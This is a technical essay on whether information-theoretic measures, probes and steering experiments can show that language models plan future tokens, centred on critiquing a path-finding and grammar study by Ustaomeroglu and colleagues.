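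Lampinen and colleagues found that features a transformer outputs earlier in a sequence also tend to have more variance, although these biases can shift or reverse with the architecture and task. If the same holds for planned text, a code would keep more information about the next word than about a word ten tokens later. The estimated information would then fall with distance even if the activations determined both words equally well. This could contribute to the rapid decline in the grammar task.

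The comparison between routes also depends on which features are large. The prompt lists both the unused correct route and the decoy. If the software always picks the most likely token, activations detailed enough to identify the prompt would completely determine both routes, and the ratio would be about 1. The ratio reached 7.60 because the code is too small to keep everything and kept more about the correct route. This is evidence that the nodes leading to the goal stand out in the activations. But the two digit features show that a network can rely equally on features that stand out to very different degrees.

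### Compressing both sides together

One can instead compress the two variables jointly, keeping what they share. *Simultaneous Dimensionality Reduction* (Abdelaleem, Roman and colleagues, 2023) compared the approaches on artificial data with 1,000 measurements on each side. In one test, the two sides shared one signal, and each also had a signal of its own and noise. The researchers then compressed each side to a single number.

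Separate compression used principal component analysis, which keeps the direction with the most variance. It recovered the shared signal poorly whenever the private signals were stronger, and increasing the samples from 300 to 3,000 didn't solve this. Regularised canonical correlation analysis, a joint method that finds correlated directions, recovered the signal almost perfectly. Separate compression also worked once it could keep two numbers per side. With 30 private signals, it needed 31 numbers to find the shared signal at every strength tested, and it was less accurate. Abdelaleem and colleagues expect autoencoders trained on one side at a time to have the same weakness, but did not test this.

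Joint compression can find links that aren't there. With 30 numbers kept on each side, chance fluctuations could produce nearly twice the true correlation. Neural estimators have a similar problem when they memorise the sample, so Abdelaleem and colleagues use held-out data to decide when to stop training. Fresh data can expose the error, because joint training cannot make the true information between the codes exceed the information between the activations.

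In *Approximating mutual information of high-dimensional variables using learned representations*, Gowri and colleagues (2024) combine the two approaches. They train two autoencoders, each of which learns to reconstruct its own input and to produce a summary that helps predict the other variable. They use half the samples for training and the other half for the estimate. The training objective links the two variables, although Abdelaleem and colleagues describe the method as compressing them independently.

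Joint training has another drawback for language models. An encoder that learns from the later text might itself predict the continuation. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained their encoders separately to avoid this.

### When fixed encoders allow a fair comparison

Some compression is necessary because raw activations almost never repeat. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues add that compression filters out small variations, such as those due to token position or attention noise, that matter for the exact output but not for planning. Butakov and colleagues prove that compression loses no shared information if it discards only noise that is independent of everything else.

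Compression can also make estimation feasible. With 5,000 pairs of small artificial images, four standard estimators failed completely on the raw pixels, but the best of them was accurate after autoencoders had compressed the images. This was a favourable test, because two or four hidden numbers determined each image and also carried the information shared between the paired images. An autoencoder could not rebuild the images well without keeping those numbers. In a language model, the prompt determines every detail of the prefix activations, so a small detail isn't necessarily independent noise, and later words may depend on it.

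The other advantage is that the encoders can stay fixed. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues train each VQ-VAE once per task and use it at every distance, so retraining cannot explain why one token scores higher than another. They conclude that any difference must come from the relationship between the variables, but one encoder can keep different features at different positions, which could also affect the scores.

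For example, suppose the state at each of two later tokens consists of two numbers, and the sign of the first number always gives the plan. The state is $(\pm 3, \pm 0.1)$ at the earlier of these tokens and $(\pm 0.1, \pm 3)$ at the later one, with every combination of signs equally likely. The four-entry codebook with the lowest squared error is $(3,0)$, $(-3,0)$, $(0,3)$ and $(0,-3)$. At the earlier token, the code gives the sign of the first number, so it shares 1 bit with the plan. At the later token, it gives only the sign of the second number, which shares 0 bits with the plan. The measured horizon therefore ends after the earlier token, even though both states determine the plan completely, the encoder is the same, and the reconstruction error is equally small at both tokens.

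This also makes the reversal on short paths less convincing, where the prefix shares more information with the decision about the second node than with the decision about the first. The model may have prepared the second node more thoroughly, or the 64 codes may distinguish second-node decisions better. Researchers could check the second explanation by measuring, at each position, how much information the decision code shares with the node the model wrote. If the code identifies the second node much more reliably than the first, the reversal could come from the codebook.

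## Does shared information show that a model planned?

Even if the compression kept everything relevant and an unlimited sample made the estimate exact, high mutual information between a model's activations and its later text wouldn't show that the model had planned. The prompt determines the activations and also constrains the later text, and two things with a common cause can share information even if neither affects the other. For example, the readings of two thermometers in the same garden are related because both depend on the weather.

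### The prompt as a common cause

Let $P$ be the prompt, $H = f(P)$ the activations that the model computes while reading it, and $F$ anything that comes later, such as the text the model writes. Processing $P$ into $H$ cannot increase its information about $F$, so

$$I(H;F) \le I(P;F)$$

Now suppose that different prompts always give different activations. The activations then identify the prompt, so $P$ is also a function of $H$, and the data-processing inequality applies in the other direction:

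$$I(P;F) \le I(H;F)$$

The two quantities are therefore equal. This proof assumes nothing about $F$, which could be a continuation that a different model or a person wrote. The activations would still share exactly as much information with that continuation as the prompt does. The value depends only on the joint distribution of prompts and continuations, so it gives no information about how the model computes.

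Holding the prompt fixed, the usual remedy for a common cause, would remove all the shared information here. The activations don't vary once the prompt is known, so $I(H;F\mid P)$ is zero whether or not the model plans. Researchers can vary the activations under a fixed prompt only by intervening on them, which makes the test a causal one.

### Do different prompts give different activations?

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that they almost always do. (A function is *injective* if it never gives two inputs the same output.) Their theorem is about the last layer's activation at the last token of the prompt, and it has these conditions:

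- The model is a transformer of the usual text-generating kind, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length.
- Its components are smooth functions of its weights, which allows activation functions such as tanh and GELU.
- The starting weights come from a continuous random distribution, such as a bell curve.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient-descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

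The proof treats the squared distance between the activations for two prompts as a function of the weights. This function is smooth enough that it must be either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues construct weights for which the distance isn't zero, so it can't be zero everywhere. Random starting weights therefore have probability zero of being in that set, and gradient descent has probability zero of moving them into it. The result extends to the full set of prefix activations in the horizon experiment, because the model computes the last activation from them.

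Real computers round their numbers, so the theorem describes an idealisation. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (Von Strauss, 2025) extends it to every layer, but its formal analysis excludes ReLU, clipped weights or gradients, and low-precision training. In practice, collisions, where two prompts produce the same activation, seem to be very rare. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found none. They also recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens exactly from GPT-2's activations. Von Strauss found no collisions in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but found a few with activations rounded to 4 bits.

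A few collisions would barely affect the argument. By the chain rule, the difference between $I(P;F)$ and $I(H;F)$ is $I(P;F\mid H)$, which is at most $H(P\mid H)$, the remaining uncertainty about the prompt once the activations are known.

The theorem also holds for untrained networks. An untrained network's activations therefore share as much information with a trained model's continuation as the trained model's own activations do, even though the untrained network can only produce gibberish.

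### What the codes keep

Any evidence of planning must therefore come from what the compression keeps. A code is computed from the activations, which the prompt determines. The codes share information with later text if prompts with the same code tend to have similar continuations. This would happen if the compression grouped prompts by a large feature that represents a plan, but also if it grouped them by topic or by their last word.

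Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested their method on artificial pairs with a known amount of shared information. They assigned each of 1,024 labels to the activations from a random ten-token prefix and to unrelated last-layer activations, then drew pairs whose labels matched with a chosen probability. The codes ranked the strengths of dependence correctly at every codebook size. The estimator did well, but the dependence came entirely from how the researchers paired the activations. No model had used one to produce the other, so the method detects dependence whatever its source.

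### The goal's neighbours in path-finding

In the path-finding task, the prefix code shared more information with the unused correct route than with a decoy. The prompt lists both, but only the correct routes reach the goal, node 2. The researchers add no stray branches to the goal, so node 2 appears exactly twice in the prompt, each time next to the last intermediate node of a correct route. A model could find those two intermediate nodes by searching the prompt for the number 2, without tracing any route.

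Ustaomeroglu and colleagues used routes with no intermediate nodes in common, so the code can't seem informative about the alternative route merely because that route reuses nodes from the one the model is about to write. This control doesn't rule out a lookup, because the alternative connects to the goal and the decoy doesn't.

A lookup alone could produce a large ratio. Consider a code that copies one node from the prompt, the neighbour of node 2 in whichever of its two connections comes first. On short paths, the alternative's two intermediate nodes have 650 possible values. Half the time, the copied node is the alternative's last one, which leaves 25 possibilities for the other. Otherwise it belongs to the route the model writes, which leaves 600 possible pairs. The code therefore shares

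$$\log_2 650 - \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 25 + \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 600\right) \approx 1.41\ \text{bits}$$

with the alternative. All it shows about the decoy is that the copied node isn't on it, which is worth $\log_2(650/600)$, or 0.12 bits. The ratio is about 12, compared with the highest measured value of 7.60. On long paths, averaging over four nodes as the researchers did, the same code would give about 6.8, compared with 1.45 and 1.82. These are not predictions for the real codes, partly because the study also compressed the short routes, but they show that such ratios don't require a search.

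The reversal on short paths has a similar explanation. The second node is one of the two next to the goal, while the first is one of at least four next to the start, since two correct routes and two decoys begin there. Looking up the goal's neighbours narrows 26 possible nodes to two, which gains 3.7 bits, while looking up the start's neighbours leaves at least four, which gains at most 2.7 bits. The prefix could therefore share more information with the second decision without the model working backwards.

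Values for nodes further from the goal would be better evidence of planning. On long paths, a lookup would produce higher values than the decoy's only for the fourth node, so higher values for the first three would suggest that the model had followed the connections back from the goal. A harder decoy would also help, such as a path that ends at the goal but is missing a connection near the start.

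The models' accuracy is better evidence of looking ahead than the ratios are. On short paths, a model that picked its first node at random from the start's neighbours would reach the goal at most half the time, because decoys never rejoin a correct route. The trained models succeeded 88 and 92 percent of the time, so their first choice must depend on connections further along. Long paths have only one decoy, so guessing the first node could succeed up to two thirds of the time. The multi-token model's 85 percent is well above that limit, but the next-token model's 60 percent is below it. The next-token model may have chosen well and gone wrong later, but its accuracy is no evidence that it looked ahead at the first step, and its ratio was still 1.45.

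### A horizon without a plan

Shared information can fall with distance because of the text alone. Suppose a text has two symbols, and each symbol repeats the previous one with probability 0.9. A model can write this text perfectly by looking only at the latest symbol. The last symbol of the prompt shares 0.53 bits with the next symbol, 0.32 bits with the one after that, and 0.08 bits with the fifth symbol after the prompt. Activations that recorded only the last symbol would give the same numbers, which would look like a planning horizon of a few tokens.

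This text comes from a *Markov process*, in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics* (2016) proves that mutual information between symbols in such a process falls exponentially with distance, except in special cases where it levels off. *Autocorrelations Decay in Texts and Applicability Limits of Language Models* (2023) restates a theorem that some context-free grammars produce a slower decline, a power law in which the information is proportional to $d^{-k}$ for distance $d$ and some constant $k$. *Rethinking the Relationship between the Power Law and Hierarchical Structures* (2025) measured roughly that pattern over the first ten positions in sequences from a probabilistic grammar, with no language model involved.

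The curve in the grammar task might therefore reflect the grammar. Researchers could check this by measuring how quickly the information shared between prefixes and later symbols falls in the training sentences, then comparing the two curves. In the path-finding task, the prompt allows only two correct routes, so for a model that always succeeds, at most 1 bit of uncertainty remains about each node, however late it comes. The task would therefore produce a high, flat curve even if the model worked out each node only when it needed it.

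The two-symbol text also shows how generated tokens carry information forward. The prompt's last symbol affects the fifth new symbol only through the four in between, so once the fourth is known, the prompt adds no information about the fifth. Similarly, in a real model, an early word can set a topic that later words follow. The prefix will then share information with those later words even if the model had not prepared them.

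### Preparation and by-products

Even if the information comes from the model's own computation, the model may not have computed it for later use. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations. In *pre-caching*, the model computes features because they will help with later tokens, even though they don't help with the next one. With *breadcrumbs*, the features that help most with the next token also happen to help with later ones. For example, while a model reads a sentence about bookkeeping, a feature for finance could improve its predictions of both the next word and a word ten tokens later.

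*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* tests whether transformers prepare information specifically for later positions, called pre-caching, or whether the information they compute for the current position also happens to be useful later. It does this by training some models *myopically*. Ordinary training adjusts the computation at each position to reduce errors both there and at later positions. Myopic training ignores the effect on later positions, so the model can still read its earlier activations but isn't trained to prepare them for later use. The first test is an artificial task that sometimes asks for a sum of sines of the ten previous inputs, which is much easier if the model computes each sine in advance. In one version, the ordinary model's error was 0.003, while the myopic model's was 1.03, close to the 1.26 from always answering zero. Transformers can therefore learn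 to pre-cache when a task rewards it.

On web text, the difference was much smaller. A GPT-2 model had a prediction error of 3.28 after ordinary training and 3.40 after myopic training. A model that could not read earlier positions had an error of 5.33, so myopic training kept about 94 percent of the benefit of reading them. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what small models do, but they found that pre-caching matters more in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters.

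Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a much larger gap in tiny models trained on children's stories, with errors of 2.53 and 3.29. The amount of pre-caching evidently depends on the text and the model. They add a third explanation, *circuit sharing*. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature learned because it helps at one position can also appear at others where it has no use.

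Rofin and colleagues then examined Gemma 2, a larger pretrained model, by removing one feature at a time and comparing the effect on the next prediction with the effect on later ones. Features that mostly affected later predictions contributed less to a linear predictor of tokens up to five ahead. They consider this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. The evidence covers only lookahead that a linear predictor can find, so the test could miss a plan in a more complicated form.

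Unlike ordinary language models, the path-finding models had no next token to predict at nearly every position in the prompt, because Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained them only on errors in the answer. Anything the models learned to compute at those positions was therefore for later use, and breadcrumbs cannot explain it. The models in the grammar task learned to predict every token, and this difference in training could explain part of the difference between the two horizon curves.

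Pre-caching is also not the same as planning. A model can compute a sine early for later use without representing any later output. A breadcrumb, however, can be part of a plan in Hanna and Ameisen's sense. For example, a feature for "accountant" helps the model choose "an" as the next word, so even myopic training would reward that feature.

### Comparisons that would help

A useful baseline would be to train the same kind of VQ-VAE on the prompt's token vectors before the first layer, with the same codebook size and number of runs, and repeat the measurements on the resulting codes. If the grammar curve fell just as slowly, there would be no reason to attribute its shape to the network. In path-finding, the alternative is little more prominent than the decoy in the raw text, so the ratio would probably be near 1. That would support the claim that the network itself makes the correct routes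 stand out, although it could still be using a lookup. The baseline depends on the compression method, because any activation code is a function of the prompt, so some compression of the text would reproduce it exactly.

An untrained network with the same architecture is another baseline. Researchers would give it the same prompts, compress its activations, and pair the codes with the *trained* model's continuations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for such comparisons. Its title refers to an experiment in which standard brain-imaging analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. In one demonstration, a simple probe used the activations of a language model with random weights to predict, better than chance, whether film reviews were positive. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, found a similar problem in a causal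 test. With a sufficiently flexible mapping, untrained language models perfectly matched an algorithm for a task they could not perform.

If the trained network's codes share much more information with the continuation than the untrained network's do, training has made predictive features more prominent, but those features could still be breadcrumbs. Repeating the horizon measurement on a myopically trained model would help to distinguish breadcrumbs from pre-caching, since any extra shared information in the ordinary model would suggest pre-caching. The existing comparison is with multi-token training, which adds an incentive to look ahead, so it doesn't show how much shared information remains when that incentive is removed.

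Researchers could also condition on the tokens the model has already written:

$$I(Z_{\text{prefix}};Z_{\text{decision}}\mid x_{T+1},\dots,x_{T+\tau})$$

Here $x_{T+1},\dots,x_{T+\tau}$ are the tokens between the prefix and the decision state. The conditional quantity is correctly zero for the two-symbol text. In a transformer, a positive value could still mean that the model rereads the prompt at the later token and computes what it needs then. Conditioning can also hide a real plan. If a model writes "an" because it plans to write "accountant", "an" reveals part of the plan, and conditioning on it removes that part from the estimate.

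Conditioning on the generated text also takes a lot of data. The grammar has 64 final symbols, so conditioning on just one expands the table from 16,384 cells to about a million. With four million sentences, the sampling bias could reach 0.19 bits. Five symbols have over a billion possible combinations, so researchers would have to compress the generated text as well, and any information lost in compression could look like planning.

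## Are information measures safer than trained probes?

Researchers more commonly look for a plan by training a probe on a model's activations and testing how well it predicts a later word. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues avoid this because a probe might work out the answer itself, and they describe their method as "free from confounding caused by learned probes". The worry is legitimate, but researchers have been measuring this problem since before the planning study, and codes have a version of it too.

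### Has the probe learned the task?

Suppose a probe predicts each word's part of speech from the network's activation for that word, and it is right 97 percent of the time. The network may have computed the part of speech, or the activation may only identify the word and the probe may have learned from its training examples that "dog" is usually a noun. If activations preserve the whole text, a flexible enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from them.

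Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn in this way. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition, and trained the same kind of probe to predict the random tags. They call this a *control task*. The network has no reason to represent random tags, so a probe can do well only by memorising which word has which tag. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. These are their results for activations from ELMo, an older language model:

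| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

A linear probe scores each tag with a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation. Adding a hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones, so the more flexible probe's accuracy is much weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes.

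A control task has to test for the specific shortcut a probe could take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Patches with states from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the outcomes among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe for planned words would need a similar control for the length and topic of the prompt.

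Selectivity is not always a good guide for choosing a probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) extracts parts of speech by prompting the language model instead of training a separate classifier. This method scored 74 percent on random tags, which would make it the least selective of the methods compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that random tags always isolate what the probe learns by itself.

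### How much effort the accuracy takes

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how hard a probe has to work. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. Both start with the same untrained probe. Alice sends a first batch of labels without any help from it, and both then train the probe on that batch. Its predictions let Alice send the next batch in fewer bits, and they continue until Bob has every label. The total is the *online code length*:

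$$L = n_1\log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{S}\ \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{batch } b}\log_2\frac{1}{q_{b-1}(y_j\mid x_j)}$$

Here $x_j$ is an activation, $y_j$ is its label and $K$ is the number of possible labels. The first of the $S$ batches contains $n_1$ labels, and $q_{b-1}$ is the probe trained on all the batches before batch $b$. If the activations have a clear structure, the probe learns it from a few examples and the code is short. If the probe has to memorise words one at a time, Alice sends many labels using nearly as many bits as she would need without a probe before it becomes useful.

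In ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context, a probe was 96.3 percent accurate on random tags and 93.7 percent accurate on real ones. This is possible because a word's random tag never changes, while its real tag can depend on the sentence. But the code length was 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. Voita and Titov then tried ten probe designs on this layer. Accuracy was higher on the random tags for eight of them, but the real tags had the shorter code length for all ten.

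The same comparison would be useful for planned rhymes. If a probe can find the rhyme word after being trained on 50 couplets, that is better evidence that the activations represent the word clearly than if it takes 50,000 couplets to reach the same accuracy.

### What a perfect probe would measure

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for weak probes. They treat probing as a way to estimate mutual information. If $T$ is the property, $R$ is the activation and $q(t\mid r)$ is the probability that the probe gives to the correct answer, then

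$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 q(t\mid r)\right]$$

The last term is the probe's average *log loss*, a penalty of 0 bits when the probe gives the right answer a probability of 1, and 1 bit when it gives the right answer a probability of one half. A better probe brings the right-hand side closer to the true mutual information. Apart from sampling error, the right-hand side cannot exceed the true value when measured on fresh examples, even if the probe learned the whole task by itself. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the best probe they can train.

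They then show that the true value is uninteresting, because a sentence's activations contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence itself does. The argument is the same one that showed activations contain as much information about later text as the prompt does, and it requires different sentences to have different activations. Pimentel and colleagues assumed this for BERT, a language model that reads whole sentences, and Nikolaou and colleagues later proved a similar property for text-generating models. A perfect probe would therefore measure how far sentences determine their grammar, which is a fact about language rather than BERT.

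Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show how far real probes are from perfect. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. BERT's activations should have at least as much information about parts of speech as fastText's vectors, because they identify the word as well as its context. But in six of eleven languages, the estimated gain from using BERT was zero or negative, including −0.13 bits in Turkish. The true gain cannot be negative, so the probes must have failed to extract information that was there. They argue that the field needs a rigorous definition of how *easy* information is to extract.

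### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, propose a definition that depends on who is reading. The researcher first chooses a class $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. The uncertainty left after seeing $X$ is the lowest average log loss that this class can approach:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}}\ \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\right]$$

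Here $f[X](Y)$ is the probability that predictor $f$ gives to the correct $Y$ after seeing $X$. *Usable information*, also called $\mathcal{V}$-information, is the improvement over predictors from the same class that see nothing, written $\varnothing$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X\to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid\varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X)$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, this quantity equals ordinary mutual information, also called Shannon information. If $\mathcal{V}$ is smaller, the quantity can be lower, and it can differ by direction because predicting $Y$ from $X$ may be easier than predicting $X$ from $Y$.

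Encryption shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a general orders either "attack" or "retreat", with equal probability. The general adds a long random string to the order and encrypts the result with a public key, using a new key for each message. Only one combination of order and random string could have produced the encrypted text, so an enemy with unlimited time could encrypt every possible combination until one matched. The key and the encrypted text together therefore contain the full 1 bit of information about the order.

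Now let $\mathcal{V}$ contain only programs that finish within a year. If the encryption is secure, none of them can predict the order noticeably better than a coin toss. Their log loss is about 1 bit with or without the encrypted text, so the usable information is about $1 - 1 = 0$ bits. Once someone decrypts the message, a simple program can read the order, and the usable information is $1 - 0 = 1$ bit.

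Decryption doesn't add any Shannon information, by the data-processing inequality, because the decrypted message is a function of what the enemy already had. The public key determines the private key, although computing the private key from it would take far too long. Decryption can still increase usable information because it carries out a step that no predictor in $\mathcal{V}$ could perform.

A neural network can do the same thing on a small scale. Suppose the prompt contains two fair coin tosses and the answer depends on whether they match. A linear probe on the two separate tosses does no better than chance, so it extracts 0 bits. If a layer computes whether they match and stores the result as one number, a linear probe on that layer extracts 1 bit.

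This makes usable information better suited to questions about planning. The prompt in the path-finding task determines both correct routes, but it takes work to find them. Shannon information cannot register that work, because the activations add nothing once the prompt is known. Usable information can, if researchers compare a probe that sees only the prompt with one that also sees the activations. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) describes this conditional version, which Hewitt and other colleagues introduced in 2021:

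$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(A\to Y\mid P) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid P) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid P,A)$$

Here $P$ is the prompt, which serves as the baseline, and $A$ is the activations. If a probe's log loss on the first intermediate node is 3 bits given the prompt alone and 1 bit given the activations as well, the network's computation has made 2 bits usable. Some of that might come from the network looking up which nodes appear next to the start. Researchers could exclude this by choosing a class $\mathcal{V}$ that can do the lookup itself, because a probe could then get the same benefit from the prompt alone.

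Usable information can also reveal a horizon in deterministic text, where the mutual information between uncompressed activations need not fall as planning gets harder. Xu and colleagues had a similar problem with artificial videos of digits that move in a fully predictable way, because every pair of frames has the same mutual information. When they measured usable information instead, with an image-predicting network as $\mathcal{V}$, they could recover the order of frames fewer than nine steps apart.

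The main drawback is that the answer depends on $\mathcal{V}$. Linear probes may miss a plan stored in a complicated form, even if the network's own later layers can read it. The definition also uses the best predictor in the class, however hard it would be to find. If the general used the same key every time, a fast program with the private key built in would belong to $\mathcal{V}$. The usable information would then be 1 bit, even though the enemy would have no practical way to find that program. Online code length is more demanding here because the probe has to learn from the examples.

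Usable information is easier to estimate reliably than mutual information if $\mathcal{V}$ is simple enough. Xu and colleagues prove that the error then typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of examples. McAllester and Stratos prove that no such guarantee exists for large values of mutual information.

### Does rescaling break usable information?

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues object that changing the units of the target can change its usable information by any amount. In their example, $X$ and independent noise $\epsilon$ each have a variance of 1, and the two targets are $Y_1 = X + \epsilon$ and $Y_2 = aY_1$. Multiplying by $a$ loses no information, so both targets have the same mutual information with $X$. But their version of usable information is based on squared error, and equals the target's variance times the fraction of it that a linear predictor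 explains. This is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$ for $Y_1$ and $2a^2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = a^2$ for $Y_2$, so with $a = 10$ the usable information rises from 1 to 100.

The calculation is right, but it applies to one choice of $\mathcal{V}$. Squared error appears because every predictor in that class has to report a bell curve of the same fixed width, whatever the scale of the target. If predictors can also choose the width, the usable information is

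$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1-R^2) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\tfrac{1}{2} = 0.5\ \text{bits}$$

for any $a$ other than zero, where $R^2$ is the fraction of variance explained. In this example, that is also the true mutual information.

The objection doesn't affect discrete targets scored by log loss. A rhyme word has no units, so relabeling "night" and "light" as 0 and 1, or as 0 and 1,000, doesn't change the probability a probe gives to the correct word. The planning study could have used such a target, because its decision states already have 64 discrete codes.

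Rescaling the *activations* is a bigger problem for the study's own method. In the earlier example, where a small coordinate encoded the plan and a large one encoded prompt length, the best grid of 64 codes recorded nothing about the plan. A linear probe would recover the full bit by giving the small coordinate a large weight, but this advantage disappears if training penalises large weights.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also report that the squared-error measure failed the easiest of the artificial tests that their codes had passed. This is surprising because each of the 1,024 prefixes has 84,480 numbers, which should be more than enough for a linear predictor to tell them apart. If a prefix and a later state match with probability $p$, the best predictor should explain about $p^2$ of the variance, or 81 percent at $p = 0.9$ and 25 percent at $p = 0.5$, so the measure should rank the cases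 correctly. The failure probably came from fitting the predictor rather than from the measure's definition.

### A target that is too easy to predict

Their other example concerns a probe's raw error. $X$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 10. One target, $Y_1$, is always 0, so $X$ has no information about it. The other, $Y_2$, equals $X$ half the time and 0 otherwise, and they calculate that it shares 1.66 bits with $X$. A probe predicts $Y_1$ perfectly and struggles with $Y_2$, so comparing raw errors could wrongly suggest that $X$ has more information about $Y_1$.

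The figure of 1.66 is correct if $X$ is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10. The entropy of $X$ is then $\log_2 10 = 3.32$ bits, and $Y_2$ reveals $X$ half the time. But they define $X$ as continuous, so half the time $Y_2$ gives $X$ to unlimited precision. The mutual information is therefore infinite, as it was for the unit that copied its input.

The mistake doesn't affect their point that raw error is misleading. Usable information avoids this problem because it measures how much a predictor improves when it is given $X$. Scoring a probe this way gives the right answer in both cases. For the constant target, the score is $0 - 0 = 0$ bits. For the version with ten whole numbers, the uncertainty about $Y_2$ is 2.66 bits without $X$ and 1 bit with it, so the score is 1.66 bits.

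### The table of counts is also a probe

The plug-in estimator used for the codes is itself a simple probe. It is a table with one row for each prefix code, and each row lists how often each decision code occurred with that prefix code. Using those frequencies as predictions gives the lowest log loss on the recorded runs that any predictor can achieve from the prefix code alone. Subtracting that loss from the entropy of the decision code gives the plug-in estimate of mutual information.

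The planning study therefore trains a probe, a lookup table with 256 rows, and scores it on the runs used to fit it. The upward bias from small samples is this table's overfitting, and testing the table on fresh runs would reveal it.

The method has an advantage over an ordinary probe. It trains the prefix encoder without the later text, and it uses a table with only 256 rows, which can't memorise a separate answer for each of a million prompts. The table would do badly on a control task that paired every prompt with a random word, which is what Hewitt and Liang want from a probe. But the method can also miss a plan that a linear probe would find easily.

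Results from the codes also depend on researchers' choices. Critics make the same complaint about probes, whose results depend on their size, training data and settings. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues had to choose codebook sizes from 64 to 1,024, the weights of four training penalties, the encoder's architecture, and rules for resetting and hiding codebook entries. They report that finding the first working configuration took time, although similar settings then worked for their other encoders. They also acknowledge that the estimated mutual information depends on how the encoder turns activations into codes. With probes, researchers have a principled way to choose between settings, because a lower log loss on fresh data means a tighter bound. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues chose their encoders by how well they rebuilt the activations, which doesn't show whether the encoders kept information about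 later text.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compared their method with probes, using the larger grammar model. They trained small neural networks on all the prefix activations, some to predict a later token and others to predict a later activation. Token accuracy was clearly above chance only for the first token the model wrote, and the error in predicting activations was similar at every distance. They call these results inconclusive and attribute them partly to the size of the inputs and targets. The probes and the codes also had different targets, so the comparison doesn't show which method extracts more information.

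A fairer test would train a probe to predict the 64 decision codes from the prefix activations and report its improvement in log loss on fresh runs. In bits, that improvement could be compared directly with the estimate from the table. The activations share at least as much information with the decision code as the prefix code does, so a score below the table's estimate would mean that the probe had failed to extract some of that information. A higher score would show that compressing the prefix had discarded useful information. Training the same kind of probe on the prompt's tokens alone would then show how much of the information the network had made easier for a probe to extract.

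## Does a model use the future information found in it?

A better probe or a better code can show that a model's activations contain information about a later word, but not that the model uses it, because neither changes the model's computation. To find out, researchers change the activations and see whether the later text changes. Rhyming couplets are the usual test, because the first line sets a rhyme that the model doesn't have to produce until about eight tokens into the second. In the largest Qwen, Llama and Gemma models that Ma and Rui tested, a probe could predict the rhyme from the activation at the line break, but replacing that activation changed the rhyme in only one of the three.

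### Steering a couplet

The first clear case of a language model using such information came from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise, writing most of the line before finding a word that both rhymed and made sense.

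To look inside the model, the researchers used a *transcoder*, a second network that imitates the model's feed-forward layers using 30 million *features*. Few features are active at once, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as a word or a sound. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

Up to this point the evidence was only decoding. Lindsey and colleagues then used *steering*, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model runs:

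1. Let the model read the first line, up to and including the line break.
2. At the line break, push the "rabbit" features below zero, leaving the text as it is.
3. Let the model write the second line.

The model now tended to end the line with "habit", and the earlier words changed to suit it. "His hunger was like a" leads naturally to an animal, while the steered model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". Adding a "green" feature from another poem made the model end the line with "green", which doesn't rhyme with "grab it". The same change had no effect at any other token.

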